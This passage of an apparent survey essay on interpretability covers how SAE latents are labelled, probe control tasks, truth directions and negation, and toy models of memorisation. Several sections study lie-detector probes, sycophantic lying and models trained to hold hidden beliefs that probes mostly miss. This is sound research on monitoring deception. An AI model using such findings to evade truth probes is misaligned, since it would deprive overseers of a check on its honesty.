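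The team also tested the latent's effect on the model's output. An SAE learns only from activation vectors, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the data that the model never uses. When the researchers removed this latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they held latents at a high value, the model generated text that matched the latents' labels. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a latent there whose activations correlated with the original latent's at 0.91. No single neuron in the first model behaved like the latent.

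This evidence supports a fairly precise name, "Arabic script". "The Arabic language" would be wrong, because the latent also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which are written in the same script. But the latent doesn't cover the whole concept, because other latents fire instead on some tokens. The researchers chose this example because it was easy to check, and noted that a simple program could not identify a concept such as text about fantasy games. Transit has the same problem, because no list of characters distinguishes a ferry timetable from a restaurant review.

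### One set of examples, many names

A label divides all texts into those that should activate a latent and those that should not. Suppose there are only 15 texts, and a labeller has seen five that all activate the latent. Each of the other ten could activate it or not, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 divisions fit what the labeller has seen. Each further text the labeller sees halves that number, but the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. Labellers deal with this by choosing a short and familiar description, which is sensible because most of the 1,024 divisions have no description much shorter than a list of texts. But "transit", "bridges and tunnels" and "ways past an obstacle" are all short and familiar, and all fit the five passages that Templeton and colleagues printed.

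In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much a name can depend on the choice of texts. BERT is a language model from 2018 that produces a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence. The researchers looked at the ten sentences in each of four corpora that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and reported historical events, while those from novels described a character taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these corpora would have had a clear label for the neuron and been confident in it.

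This neuron was not unusual. Annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the corpora. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions in the activation space, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

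The researchers attribute the illusion mostly to the geometry of the corpora. Suppose a sentence's vector has only two numbers, and the first is the neuron's activation. Quora questions about songs are at (3, 5) and those about cooking at (1, 5), while Wikipedia sentences with dates are at (3, −5) and those about plants at (1, −5). The second number separates the corpora. The neuron's activation is 3 for both songs and dates, so its top sentences are about songs in one corpus and dates in the other. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the edge of a corpus tend to look alike. People's readiness to see patterns adds to the effect. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set of sentences and another only 0.56.

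Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers counted how often common words occurred as a neuron's activation increased. In any single corpus, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora. Chance alone would produce about 1.7% in one corpus and almost none in all four. A label can therefore describe something real in BERT, but results from a single corpus greatly overstate how much.

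BERT's neurons are not SAE latents, and a more varied corpus should reduce the problem. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that they may have avoided it by using many kinds of text and by studying neurons that each predict a specific next token. They accept that it could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The choice of corpus matters for SAEs too. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B and found that an average of 15% of the latents in a layer never fired on their sample of web text, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

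### Labels from experiments

A labeller can also test a label on newly written texts instead of relying on a corpus for counterexamples. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes several explanations for a latent, writes sentences to test them, and accepts, rejects or revises each explanation depending on the activations. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, labelled one latent in the model Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using *n't*". Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, so *SAGE* narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". In another model, it replaced a label about land-based habitats, animals and planets with the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. It also replaced a label about errors in Java programs with the string "IllegalArgument".

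In each of these cases, the original label named a general class, but the tests supported a particular piece of text. Han and colleagues picked the cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens, but the overall results suggest it may be common. They asked a language model to write sentences from each label and counted the share that activated the latent at more than half of its maximum in the original examples. Across four layers in each of three models, this share ranged from 0.09 to 0.75 for the Neuronpedia labels and from 0.23 to 0.97 for the revised ones, rising in all twelve layers. The sample was small, with ten latents per layer. The threshold is also strict, so if a latent represented a prototype, many genuine instances would activate it too weakly to count.

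This measure also favours narrow labels. If a latent activates on ferries, trains and bridges, every sentence about a ferry will activate it, so the label "ferries" would get a perfect score. Han and colleagues therefore also used a form of simulation on unseen passages, which should show that the label leaves out trains and bridges. The gains on this test were much smaller, and in one layer of Qwen3-4B the correlation stayed at 0.65.

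### Labels from outputs

Some latents are hard to describe by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It tends to be active where such a word is likely to come next, but the preceding texts have no simple property in common. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score about 0.5.

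They proposed to label such latents by their effects. In intervention scoring, a language model estimates how likely a label is after reading text that the model being studied wrote with the latent turned up, and again after reading that model's ordinary text. If the probability of the label "reputation" is 0.10 after the altered text and 0.02 after the ordinary text, the score is ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.6. They compare interventions of the same strength, because a very strong one can make the model produce almost the same words every time, and such text is easy to describe. On average, latents with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that seem uninterpretable may only have the wrong kind of label.

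The word "reputation" then describes what the model is about to write, while a label based on the same latent's inputs would describe what the model has read. The two labels can differ. For example, a labeller who looked only at the transit latent's effect on the grocery-store answer could call it "bridges", even if it also fires on texts about ferries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) combine evidence from inputs and outputs in a single description. This gives the labeller more to work with, but a single phrase can hide a mismatch between the two.

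### Several labels for one latent

The methods so far usually produce one label for each latent, but Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) produce five in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They collect about 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's or latent's activations, group them by similarity into five clusters, and have a language model label each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier researchers had listed as possibly having a single meaning, the labels included quantities and indefinite articles.

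To score a label, they have a language model write ten texts about it and compare the activations with those for 1,000 control texts. The score, called AUC, is the proportion of pairs of one label text and one control text in which the label text has the higher activation. For example, if two label texts have activations of 5 and 2 and two control texts have 3 and 1, the AUC is 0.75, because the label text is higher in three of the four pairs. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single labels from the method of Bills and colleagues. But the average over all five labels was 0.65, so much of the advantage could come from choosing the best label after seeing the scores, which a method with a single label can't do.

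The best labels for SAE latents scored close to chance, at 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for a Gemma model, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons have more reliable interpretations than latents. The low scores may be partly an artefact, because the formula they give counts a tie as a failure, and a latent that activates on neither text in a pair produces a tie.

They also measure how similar the five labels are, and treat low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. For eight neurons and latents, this mostly agreed with the judgements of seven people. For instance, the measure classed a latent whose labels all concerned time as having one meaning. But it could misclassify a general feature. A latent that represents transit might have clusters about bridges, tunnels, trains, ferries and airports, and the labels would differ considerably because the concept has varied instances. Someone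 still has to decide whether one concept covers all five clusters, and whether the latent also fires on instances outside them.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical way to compare a latent with a concept. Like class nominalists, Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat a concept as the set of its instances, in this case activation vectors. A latent also corresponds to a set, made up of all the vectors that activate it. A label is correct to the degree that the two sets coincide.

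They define three relations between the sets, each stricter than the last in what it asks of the latent:

- Detection (unrelated to the score of that name) requires the latent to fire on all instances, even if it also fires on other things. A latent that is always active would detect every concept.
- Separation requires it to fire on all instances and on nothing else in the data.
- Approximation requires the sets to match, up to a small error, in the whole activation space, including regions without data.

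Suppose all instances of a concept are at 3 on a line and all other texts are at −3. A latent that fires on every positive number separates them perfectly, but it would also fire on a new kind of text that turned up at 1,000. Tests on a corpus can at best support the claim that a latent separates instances from other texts in that corpus, but people who call a latent "transit infrastructure" generally expect the name to be accurate for new texts too.

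Some concepts cannot be separated by one latent. A ReLU latent is active when w · x + b is positive, which in two dimensions means on one side of a straight line. The convex hull of a set is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all its points. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU latent can separate a concept if and only if the convex hull of its instances shares no point with the convex hull of the non-instances, including the edge of the non-instances' hull.

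For a case where this fails, suppose texts about ferries (F) are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A bridge (B) is at (2, 0), a tunnel (T) at (−2, 0), a railway (R) at (0, 2) and a plane (P) at (0, −2):

```
          R
      F       F
  T               B
      F       F
          P
```

The centre, (0, 0), is halfway between two of the ferries and also halfway between the bridge and the tunnel. The value of w · x + b at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. The value at the centre must therefore be positive if a latent fires on every ferry, and zero or negative if it fires on neither the bridge nor the tunnel. So a latent that fires on every ferry must also fire on the bridge, the tunnel or both.

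Four latents can separate the ferries if one counts only the texts on which all four are active:

| Text | ReLU(1.5 − x) | ReLU(1.5 + x) | ReLU(1.5 − y) | ReLU(1.5 + y) | All active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferries | 0.5 or 2.5 | 0.5 or 2.5 | 0.5 or 2.5 | 0.5 or 2.5 | yes |
| Bridge | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | no |
| Tunnel | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | no |
| Railway | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | no |
| Plane | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | no |

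Someone who labelled these latents by their strongest activations would call them "tunnels", "bridges", "planes" and "railways". None would be labelled "ferries", although together they pick out the ferries exactly. So even if no latent is named after a concept, that is poor evidence that the dictionary lacks the concept.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite group of latents can separate a concept only if no non-instances lie inside the convex hull of the instances or come arbitrarily close to it. For example, if a text about a cargo ship were at (0, 0), any ReLU latent that fired on all the ferries would also fire on that text, so adding latents would not separate it from the ferries.

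These theorems concern which latents could exist, and training might not find them. In an experiment on artificial two-dimensional data, the F1 score for a concept surrounded by others rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven, in the best of ten training runs. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed instances, and is 1 for a perfect match. The theorems also don't apply directly to Top-K SAEs, where a latent's activity depends on how it ranks against the others.

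The researchers also studied 36 SAEs of the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the first letter of a token as the concept because it is clear which tokens begin with a given letter. For each letter, they selected the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these latents approximately matched their letter. The latent for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and many of the others tended to fire on tokens with the letter in second place. The researchers' rule for describing the *b* latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Testing on held-out examples is the usual precaution against overconfidence in a label, but it wasn't enough here because the held-out tokens were too similar to those used to find the rule.

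### Concepts without a human name

A latent that matches no familiar concept may be a poor latent, or it may match a concept that people have no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for the second possibility in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, people and machines share some concepts, but others belong only to people or only to machines. Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for the unshared concepts. A model would learn each word as a new token with its own vector, and people could then use the word to refer to a machine's concept or to teach the machine a human one.

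Zhang and colleagues connect this with an argument by Nick Cammarata (2026) about a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers have long used it as an example of polysemanticity. Cammarata suggests it detects a single shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, the neuron seemed to have two meanings only because people have separate words for cats and cars but no word for the shape.

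Combinations of latents are a milder example. In the Gemma SAEs, one latent fired on forms of "add" and another on verbs to do with sorting. Both were active on "add", "insert" and "delete". English has no common word for this group, but a programmer would easily recognise them as operations that change a list. Zhang and colleagues found a good rule for 31% of such combinations. Others had no apparent meaning, even when the latents fired together 18 times as often as expected.

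The set-based definition doesn't determine which unnamed sets should count as concepts. If any set of inputs is a concept, every latent has one by definition, even one that training left useless. Cammarata's proposal is more informative because it could be wrong. If the neuron detects a shape, it should respond to other objects with that shape and not to cats in poses that lack it. If it responded to cats and cars from every angle but to nothing else of the same shape, "cats and cars" would be the better description. A new word needs the same kind of test, because the examples people or models learn it from also fit many different extensions.

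## What does a successful probe show about a model's concepts?

Researchers name a probe after the labels in its training data. If they train a probe to separate nouns from other words, they call the direction formed by its weights the noun direction, regardless of what the probe detects.

A probe can identify nouns accurately for three reasons. The model may represent nouns as a class, and the probe detects that representation. The model may represent only which word it is processing, and the probe has learned from its training labels which words are nouns. Or the probe may respond to something that tends to accompany nouns, such as a preceding "the". The name "noun" describes the model's own grouping only in the first case.

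Image models raise the same problem. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which are probe directions. To get one for stripes, they train a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors of striped images from those of random images. They then measure the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along this direction raises the network's "zebra" score. If most of the striped images showed animals, the direction could partly represent animals and still pass this test.

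### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn from labels alone. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "ferry" might count as a preposition throughout. Grammar doesn't help with these tags. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined

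selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and found large differences between probes that looked equally good:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised enough random tags to score 71.2%, although researchers often choose linear probes because they seem too simple to memorise much. A second task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. A probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the random version of this task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

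Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's layers with an untrained network on top of the same word representations, the probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer than from the second. If so, a probe on the first layer could succeed partly by storing a list of nouns. The class "noun" would then exist in the probe, as in class nominalism, and the model would supply only the individual words.

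*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a control task. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task of random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Because the random tags depend on the word, and the representation contains information about the word, the probe's success on the control task comes partly from the representation. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the property.

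High selectivity has a limit too, because a control rules out only the correlate it was built for. Assigning random tags to words tests whether a probe memorises words, but a probe that responds to a preceding "the" could still pass. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning will help it when inserted into a run without that reasoning. Vectors from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control for this shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUROC is the AUC described earlier, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

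### Truth and negation

Truth is a demanding test of generality because true statements share no topic or wording. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on the language model OPT 6.7B using 6,084 statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya," on six topics. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth to see whether the probe had found truth regardless of subject matter. Accuracy on the sixth topic was fairly high.

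Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on the larger LLaMA 30B and added a seventh dataset, on capitals. On topics left out of training, accuracy ranged from 69 to 97%. The best results were for capitals, which overlap with the dataset on cities. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half of these were true, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges below cover three late layers:

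| Training data | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other topics, without the negated sets | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
| All topics, plus negations from the other of these two topics | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is more informative than one of 50%, because the probe tends to get the answer backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different statements.

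Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested a candidate for this feature, namely close association, in the sense that "Beijing" and "China" belong together. Suppose the first number in an activation vector is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 2 if the city and country belong together and −2 if they don't. One simple way to train a probe is to take half the difference between the average vector for true statements and the average for false ones:

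| Statement | Vector | Probe trained on the first two, (1, 2) | Probe trained on all four, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 (wrong) | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −3 (wrong) | 1 |

The first probe classifies every statement it was trained on correctly and every negation incorrectly, even though the model in this example represents truth perfectly in its first number. A probe that fails on negations hasn't isolated truth, but the model may still represent it.

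Marks and Tegmark studied three sizes of LLaMA-2 with short, unambiguous statements: 1,496 about cities, 354 about Spanish words, 1,980 each of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and negations and combinations of some of these. They also considered whether a truth probe might only measure how probable a text is. In the 70B model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for city statements but −0.63 for negated city statements. A direction that identifies truth in both datasets therefore can't be measuring probability alone.

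Marks and Tegmark report that in the smallest model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in one direction for "larger" and in the opposite direction for "smaller". In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both. They also report that probes trained on one dataset transfer to others with different topics and sentence structures. They take this as evidence that large models represent the truth of simple factual statements in a general way.

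Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar progression within one model, Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 of 32 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every false statement above every true one. By the middle layers it handled both kinds. However, Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers of a 60-layer model (52, 56 and the last), so probing too early can't explain their failures. Their probes were small neural networks rather than linear, and their statements were more varied. Either difference could have mattered.

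Some of the transfer that Poulis and colleagues found is hard to explain by a shared topic. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, negations of those statements, and pairs of them. But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on claims that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the vectors contained information about whether the count was right, but mostly not along the two-city probe's direction.

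The direction also changed with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before the simple statements about cities, the direction they found was almost perpendicular to the one they found without the question. Someone looking for a single truth direction in this model would find a different one depending on the layer, the task and the prompt.

### One truth direction or several?

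*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for correct answers, trained on seven datasets, generally transfer only between similar tasks, and that probes restricted to a few coordinates use almost entirely different coordinates for each task. On this evidence, models seem to have a separate notion of truth for each task. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue instead that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them.

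Researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also tested sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user, and cases where a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. In the pretending cases the user expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. They took other tests from earlier honesty benchmarks.

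| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | New examples from the same domain | above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | The other four | high |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | New examples from each domain | high |

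The transfer among the five kinds of truth is good evidence for something general, since a probe trained on arithmetic-like definitions or on facts about Frodo had no training examples from the other domains. But one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the statements for four of the five, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. If Gemini's false statements had a recognisable style, that style could carry over from one domain to the next.

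The result for joint training is harder to interpret, because a probe trained on two domains can succeed on both even if they have nothing in common in the model. Suppose facts vary only in the first of two numbers, with true ones at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while sycophancy varies only in the second, with honest answers at (0, 1) and sycophantic ones at (0, −1). A probe trained on facts has the direction (1, 0) and is at chance on sycophancy. A probe trained on both has the direction (1, 1) and is perfect on both. The researchers then have one direction for all honesty only because they gave two unrelated things the same label. Ying and colleagues take the joint-training result to confirm that general directions exist. Testing the probe on a domain left out of the joint training would distinguish a general direction from a combination of unrelated ones.

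The expectation-inverted cases also make it doubtful that the joint direction represents truth in the ordinary sense. To do well in all cases, the joint probe has to give a true statement a high score normally and a low one after the instruction to pretend. Its score could depend on whether a statement meets expectations, or on several narrower cues added together.

Perpendicular probe directions are only weak evidence against a shared concept. Suppose one probe has the weights (1, 5) and another has (1, −5), but the second input is always zero. The probes give identical answers, although the cosine similarity of their directions is −0.92. In the 70B model, the data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most weights hardly affect a probe's answers. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, while a version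 that discounts dimensions with little variation explained 98%. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that a concept may occupy a subspace of several dimensions. Each dataset would then reveal a different direction in that subspace, and each direction would correctly represent part of the concept.

The model's own training also affects how well a probe works. In the 70B model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy before the model was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards.

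### From prediction to cause

A probe can find truth in an activation vector without the model ever using it. Joshi and colleagues rank evidence on a ladder of three rungs, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and argue that evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. They illustrate it with refusal. For truth it would look like this:

| Evidence | Question | What it supports | What it leaves open |
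|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | Do the activations predict whether a statement is true? | Truth is readable from this layer | Whether the model represents truth here or uses it |
| Interventional | Does changing the activations change the model's answers? | This change affects answers under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | For this particular statement, would a different activation have changed the answer? | A causal claim about this one case | Other statements, without a model of how the parts interact |

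Accuracy, selectivity and transfer between datasets show that a probe can read information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked the model to judge it. They then replaced one activation vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Toronto. Replacing some of the vectors, including those at the end of the statement, shifted the answer towards "TRUE". This shows that the model uses something in those vectors, but the swap changes everything in them, not only information about truth. Marks and Tegmark also tried a more specific intervention, intended to make the model treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

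The direction that best predicts whether a statement is true may not be the best one to change if the goal is to affect the model's output. Suppose the vectors for true statements are (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and those for false statements are (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The direction (1, −1) separates them perfectly, and logistic regression would find it. But adding (2, 0), the difference between the true and false averages, turns each false vector into a true one. In line with this, Marks and Tegmark found that probes based on the difference between averages classified about as well as other probes and had more effect on the model's output.

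To test generality by intervention, Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along truth directions on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The questions also tested only factual knowledge, which favours directions trained on facts. Still, the results are consistent with Ying and colleagues' suggestion that the general direction is a sum of domain-specific directions produced by training the probe, and that the model uses only the domain-specific ones.

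Stronger causal evidence for a direction does not show that it represents a more general concept. The domain-specific truth directions have better causal evidence than the general one. Showing that a model has a general concept of truth requires interventions that work across many domains, and most papers have only part of this evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to assert more than the method supports, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

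### What the training set contributes

The second probe in the Paris example was more general than the first only because its training set included negations, which broke the link between truth and association, so the probe could no longer rely on association. Varied training data can thus reveal a general feature that was already in the model. In the sycophancy example, however, varied data produced a direction with no counterpart in the model. A probe can score high across all its training domains in either case.

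A probe can do better when its training data match the test less closely. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. The probes trained on simple statements can't have succeeded by learning the exam format, because their training data included no exam questions. Simple statements may contain fewer accidental cues than exam questions, which would help a probe find a direction that transfers.

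A cue can be present in every training example without anyone noticing. In ordinary text, a true statement is usually also what the speaker believes and what the listener expects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated some of these by having three language models play characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They collected 8,916 responses and tested eight probes from earlier work. Many failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers by the same character. A probe that detects conspiracy theorists can be mistaken for a lie detector if only the false answers come from conspiracy theorists.

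The same gap appears between lying on request and lying because of training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested probes on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and found that they detected prompted lies better in more capable models. The same kinds of probe did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A judge that read those models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

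von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth varies independently of the concepts that usually accompany it. This would help with every correlate that researchers think to vary, as negations did for association. It can't help with correlates they haven't thought of, and Levinstein and Herrmann expected this to remain a problem for probes trained on labelled examples, however many kinds of sentence the training set contains.

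## Does training store general features or individual examples?

The directions inside a language model depend on its training data, just as a probe's direction does. The model could lower its loss on its training texts either by learning properties that many of them share or by storing the texts themselves. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a network small enough that they could plot whether it had learned general features or stored individual examples.

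### A network that stores its training examples

They took the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition with unlimited data, and trained it on a limited number of examples. Each example is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so about ten features are active in an average example. The researchers then scaled every example to length 1. The network compresses an example x into a much shorter vector h, with only two numbers in the main experiment, and tries to rebuild x from it:

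h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′.

A smaller case has eight features and four training texts. The first text has the features "ferry" at 0.6 and "rain" at 0.8, and each of the other texts has two features of its own at the same two values. With b = 0, the network can rebuild all four texts exactly by giving them the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The column of W for "ferry" is then (0.6, 0) and the column for "rain" is (0.8, 0). The first text produces 0.6 × (0.6, 0) + 0.8 × (0.8, 0) = (1, 0), and the second step turns this vector into 0.6 for "ferry", 0.8 for "rain" and 0 for the other six features.

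Suppose a new text contains only a ferry, at strength 1. Its vector is (0.6, 0), and the network returns 0.36 for "ferry" and 0.48 for "rain", although the text doesn't mention rain. The direction (1, 0) represents one particular text containing both a ferry and rain, rather than ferries in general. But someone who labelled it from the text that activates it most could easily call it "ferries".

Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the available space each training example receives:

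Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the vector for example i, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples. Each of the four texts above gets 1/(1 + 0 + 1 + 0), or half a dimension. Applying the same formula to the columns of W gives each feature's share, which is 0.18 for "ferry" and 0.32 for "rain".

When the real experiment had few training examples, the network arranged them at the corners of a regular polygon. With T examples, each received 2/T of a dimension, while the feature columns were scattered irregularly. With many examples, the network instead arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Each of the five received notably less than 2/5 of a dimension, probably because the other features, though individually small, together add substantially to the sum in the formula.

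Single training examples are ideal for superposition because two are never the input at the same time, so the network can pack them much more tightly than features that sometimes occur together. With 100 examples on a circle, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart, and each projects onto the next at 0.998 of its full strength. The constants can subtract the 0.998, and large weights can amplify the remaining 0.002. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could store any number of examples this way, as long as they share no features. Henighan and colleagues suggest that language models might recite memorised text by a similar method, since reserving a neuron for each passage would be very wasteful.

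### From examples to features

The networks stored individual examples when trained on up to about 1,000, and learned features when trained on more than about 10,000. Between those sizes, the error on new examples rose before it fell, a pattern that is a form of double descent. The increase was small. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, put the original peak at about 1.01, and a network that returned only zeros would score exactly 1. In his own networks, the error reached 5,000, and features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain these differences. In another replication, Marius Hobbhahn found the transition with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers, so it isn't specific to one type of network component.

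Jermyn also tested what determines when features appear. Changing the weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, made no difference, but the number of times each feature occurred did. Networks with very different sparsities all learned features once each feature had occurred about ten times, though the pattern was less regular in networks with more dimensions. The number of occurrences probably matters because a feature has to occur in several combinations before anything distinguishes it from the features that occur with it. If "ferry" occurs only in the rainy text, nothing in the data separates it from "rain". Locke's child similarly had to meet several people before it could leave out what was peculiar to each.

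Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2023) revised part of this account. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan tried a range of learning rates and found that when there are fewer than about 500,000 examples, storing examples fits the training data better than learning features. The earlier networks trained on 10,000 examples had therefore learned features only because training failed to find the best fit. Between 1,000 and 500,000 examples, the best-fitting networks stored clusters of examples that had features in common. A cluster is more general than a single example, but it still depends on which examples are in the data. The team presented these results as preliminary and expected such training failures to be less common in larger networks.

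A network can also store both examples and features. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored the repeated example next to four features, where a fifth would normally have been. Two or three repetitions did not have this effect. So evidence that some of a network's directions represent general features doesn't show that the others do.

### Is a stored example a general sign?

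A stored training example is particular, but Berkeley's account also requires it to stand for a class, and nothing in the toy model makes it do so. Berkeley's geometer ignores the right angle in the diagram, whereas the network above adds rain to every ferry. To represent ferries in general, the stored text would need a later computation that uses the ferry and ignores the rain. The toy model has none, because its only task is to return its input.

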